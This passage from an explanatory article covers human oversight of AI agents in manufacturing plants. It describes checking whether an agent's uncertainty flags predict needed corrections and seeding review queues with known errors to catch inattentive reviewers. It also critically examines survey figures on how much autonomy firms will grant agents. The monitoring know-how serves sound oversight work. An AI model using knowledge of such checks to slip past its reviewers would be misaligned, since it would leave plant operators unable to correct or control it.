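Another of his measures is whether the cases the agent marks as uncertain are the ones that need correction. The plant has to check some of the confident cases too, for comparison. Suppose 20 of 50 uncertain proposals (40 per cent) needed correction, compared with 4 of 200 confident ones (2 per cent). The agent's marking would then be useful. If the two rates were similar, escalating the cases it marks as uncertain would be little better than picking cases at random.

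A plant can also check its reviewer by counting rejections. With 1,008 proposals a week, a 1 per cent error rate and a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors, the plant should see about nine rejections a week. A week with none is very unlikely unless the agent has improved or the reviewer has stopped reading. Adding known errors to the queue is the most direct way to tell which, and it also lets the plant measure the share of errors its own reviewer catches.

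### What companies say they will accept

Van Schalkwyk writes that only 4 per cent of organisations want to avoid AI agents entirely, while 67 per cent refuse to give them full control. Both figures are based on an LNS Research survey about supply networks. LNS reports the 4 per cent but not the 67 per cent, which Van Schalkwyk seems to have calculated by subtracting from 100 the 33 per cent of respondents who wanted agents to act without human intervention.

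The subtraction may be wrong, because a further 17 per cent wanted agents to be both responsible and accountable for their actions. If that was a separate answer, half of the respondents wanted agents that act alone, so at most half refused. LNS's posts don't give the sample size. The 33 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 respondents, or about 5 with 400. The survey covers work such as scheduling and forecasting, so it is weak evidence of what people would accept from an agent operating a control valve.

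In the same LNS survey, 29 per cent of the companies it classes as leaders would take humans out of the loop entirely, compared with 11 per cent of followers. LNS attributes this readiness to governance, but the figures alone can't show that, because leaders may differ from followers in many other ways, including how much risk they can bear.

One survey points toward caution. Smart Industry's *New survey says manufacturers prefer AI copilots over autonomous agents* reports that 53 per cent of 369 manufacturers preferred AI that assists people, 22 per cent preferred autonomous agents, and 25 per cent were unsure. The software company Rootstock sponsored the survey, and the data are from 2024, before most of today's agents existed. The survey also defined agents as working without human oversight, so respondents who wanted an agent to act while an operator watched had no obvious answer to choose.

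Expectations for the next few years are higher. In a survey by the technology companies TCS and AWS, reported in Smart Industry's *Study*, 74 per cent of respondents expected agents to make between 11 and 50 per cent of routine production decisions without human approval by 2028. In a 2026 Manufacturing Leadership Council survey cited by MIT Technology Review Insights, 40 per cent of manufacturers expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030. However, AVEVA's chief product officer, Rob McGreevy, expects AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks.

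Deloitte found that 71 per cent of energy, resources and industrial companies plan to deploy agentic AI within two years, but only 25 per cent report a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Panigrahi cites Deloitte for the claim that about one manufacturer in five has a model reliable enough to run unsupervised, but this claim seems to have come from misreading a figure about governance models as one about AI models.

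TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* cites a 2026 study in which companies kept human verification because they couldn't yet prove that agents work reliably in production. According to Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026), 12 per cent of manufacturers are confident they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance, and 7 per cent have a tested plan for responding to an AI incident. Without such a plan, a plant may discover during an incident that nobody on shift knows how to withdraw the agent's write access.
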